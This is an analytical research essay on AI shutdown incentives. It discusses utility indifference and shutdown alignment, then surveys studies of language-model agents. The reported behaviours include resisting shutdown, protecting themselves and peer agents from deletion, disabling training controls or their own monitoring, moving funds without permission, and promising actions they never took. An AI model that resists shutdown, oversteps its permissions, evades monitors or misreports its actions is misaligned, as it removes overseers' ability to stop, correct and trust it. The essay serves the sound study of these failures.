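Even the weak result rests on four assumptions. The system's best plan for its task must leave the human vigilant, and it must leave the system and its helpers able to shut down. The system must give some probability to each instruction, and shutting down must never leave people worse off than the neutral level. The first two assumptions rule out the green light, the worn brakes and the cart, so the proof shows conditions under which utility indifference is enough, but not that those conditions are common. Carey and Everitt give a counterexample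 in which an indifferent system manipulates its operator for a small gain in task reward. The operator sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they would have preferred, and the average result is −0.25, worse than shutting down at the start. A system with causal indifference makes the same choice.

Carey and Everitt propose a system that maximises its reward subject to all three conditions. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution refer to what people truly value. Designers who could write that down could simply tell the system to pursue it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the human, or penalties for large and irreversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance to hold with certainty.

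They also define shutdown alignment, which means shutting down whenever a vigilant human would want it, with or without a request. A halting reward is meant to produce this behavior, as when a robot brakes for a child without being told to. A shutdown-aligned system can still take control away from people. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It shuts down when it should, but a user who just wanted it to obey couldn't make it do so.

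### A request as a reason to stop

Tests on language models give some evidence about systems that nobody has made indifferent to shutdown. In the maths test by Schlatter and colleagues, an instruction to comply with shutdown almost eliminated resistance in GPT-5 and o3, but not in Grok 4. According to Thorstad, the researchers then told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and it still resisted 67% of the time. When they said that this instruction took priority over all others, the rate fell to 2%.

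In Google DeepMind's tests, clearer instructions ended such resistance, even when the researchers told the models that a more capable system would replace them. That condition should have been the most likely to reveal a strong drive to survive. Thorstad adds that the original test covered a single harmless task and most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

His view that a request gives a system reasons to stop helps explain these results. A model told only that the next problem will trigger a shutdown has no evidence that the shutdown would do more than interrupt its work. A clear request, by contrast, is evidence of danger, and defying it would disregard somebody's wishes.

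Unlike an indifferent robot, a robot that treats requests as evidence has a reason to keep its stop button working, because the button gives it information it needs. In the example of the drip stand, waiting for the nurse was worth 9 points and the robot's best choice without her was worth 0, so the robot would give up as much as 9 points to get a broken button repaired. This advantage lasts only while the robot trusts the nurse more than its own judgement, and a programming mistake of the kind Carey described in 2017 could remove that trust.

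It is a separate question whether a trained system would honour requests in unfamiliar situations. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state that the system could keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. This second function favours staying on if the system gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, most of the possible reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work this way. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. His reply is convincing against the assumption of equal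 likelihood. It is less reassuring about stop orders, because Grok 4's behaviour depended so heavily on the wording of the order.

### Survival, persistence or carelessness

Newer tests separate the possible motives better. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an approved method and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the controls that were about to end a training run. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models were responsible for two-thirds of these cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

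| Change to the task | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Approved method no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to critical stakes | −0.5 |

The models' behaviour was consistent with over-persistence. A review of the records confirmed 83 shortcuts, and in 74 of them the model had tried the approved method first. When one budget task became impossible, GLM-5.1 moved another team's credits without permission and said that the finance department would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

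*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more resistance when agents made decisions about themselves. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent, for example, to accept deletion, hand over its work or report its own fault, then leaves the decision to the agent. Across 15 models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents that resisted gave different reasons: what would happen to them (37% of cases), the task (30%) or the effect on other people (19%).

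The agent's stated reasons can be wrong, so changes in its behaviour are better evidence of its motives. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases where it cited its own fate fell from 10% of all episodes to 3%, while cases where it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases where it cited the task roughly halved, and those where it cited its own fate didn't change. Two separate motives would produce this pattern.

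Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in who or what would bear the consequences:

| Decision | Condition | Rate of self-preservation or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Label data for a lie detector | It will monitor the agent itself | 21% |
| | It will monitor another agent or an employee | 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | 24% |
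| | The score has no such consequence | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and erase its memory | Nothing else is lost | 10% |
| | A free clinic's only notes are lost too | 54% |

The first two comparisons are the best evidence so far that some agents protect themselves and not just their work. A model could do this without any feeling about survival, by acting out a character that has one. The scenarios also combined pressures that are uncommon in ordinary work, the simulated person never argued back, and most models ran each scenario only twice. The 26.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents resist in real use, though the differences within each pair are harder to dismiss.

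The clinic's notes show a problem with rewards for stopping. An agent that cares about patients has a reason to resist a shutdown that would hurt them. A hospital robot with a strong aversion to harm might refuse to stop while carrying insulin, and it could be wrong about how urgent the delivery was. Designers can reduce the conflict by arranging for someone else to deliver the insulin, which also removes most of the reason the task gives the robot to continue.

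AI systems may also resist the shutdown of other AI systems. When Zhang and colleagues asked agents to shut down a related agent, such as a copy of the same model, the agents directly interfered with the shutdown in 70% of the cases where they resisted. Models also acted to preserve one another in University of California research reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggested that the models might have done this because of a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, a built-in reluctance to cause harm could make a group of agents harder to stop than a single one.

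The third possible explanation is that the system attaches no importance to the safeguard. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Indifference to safeguards fits this behaviour at least as well as a wish to survive. A system with no hostility towards a monitor or the people behind it can still remove the monitor because it is in the way, just as the compensated robot would skip its brake service.

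Over-persistence is the best-supported explanation across these studies, and self-protection is well supported in some models under pressure. Exact compensation could reduce both, to the extent that agents resist stopping because they expect more reward from continuing. It would not reduce carelessness towards safeguards, and might increase it.

### Telling the motives apart

Each explanation predicts a different response when researchers change the test. In this table, interference means any action that disables or weakens a stop.

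| Change to the test | Wish to survive | Over-persistence | Indifference to safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause replaces deletion, and the same work is lost | Less interference | No change | No change |
| Another system is certain to finish the work | No change | Less interference | No change |
| Interfering slows the agent's own work slightly | Little change | Little change, if the stop would end the task | Interference ends |

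Zhang and colleagues have tried versions of the first two changes. The third would identify indifference, because an indifferent system by definition would give up nothing to avoid being stopped. Researchers would have to judge the results by what agents do, because what agents said matched what they did in only 43% of the cases of resistance. In another 35%, the agent promised to take the step and never did.

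They would also need shutdown requests that an agent has no good reason to doubt. Biyani and colleagues do this by inserting a request into a recording of an agent's earlier work and letting the agent check the request's digital signature. If the agent ignores a request it has verified, it can't be doing so because it suspects a forgery.

None of these studies tested whether an agent helps to keep its own stop button working. Researchers could test this by training identical agents with an ordinary reward, exact compensation, DReST or causal indifference, and training one more to treat stop orders as evidence of danger. During unrelated work, each agent would come across a broken stop button that takes a minute to report, and could start a helper with or without its own stop button. A person would watch only some of the runs. If the agents trained for indifference obeyed every order but left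 the button broken, designers would have to give them a separate reason to keep it working. If those agents reported the fault as often as the agent that treats orders as evidence, the weaknesses that Carey and Everitt proved would matter much less in trained systems.
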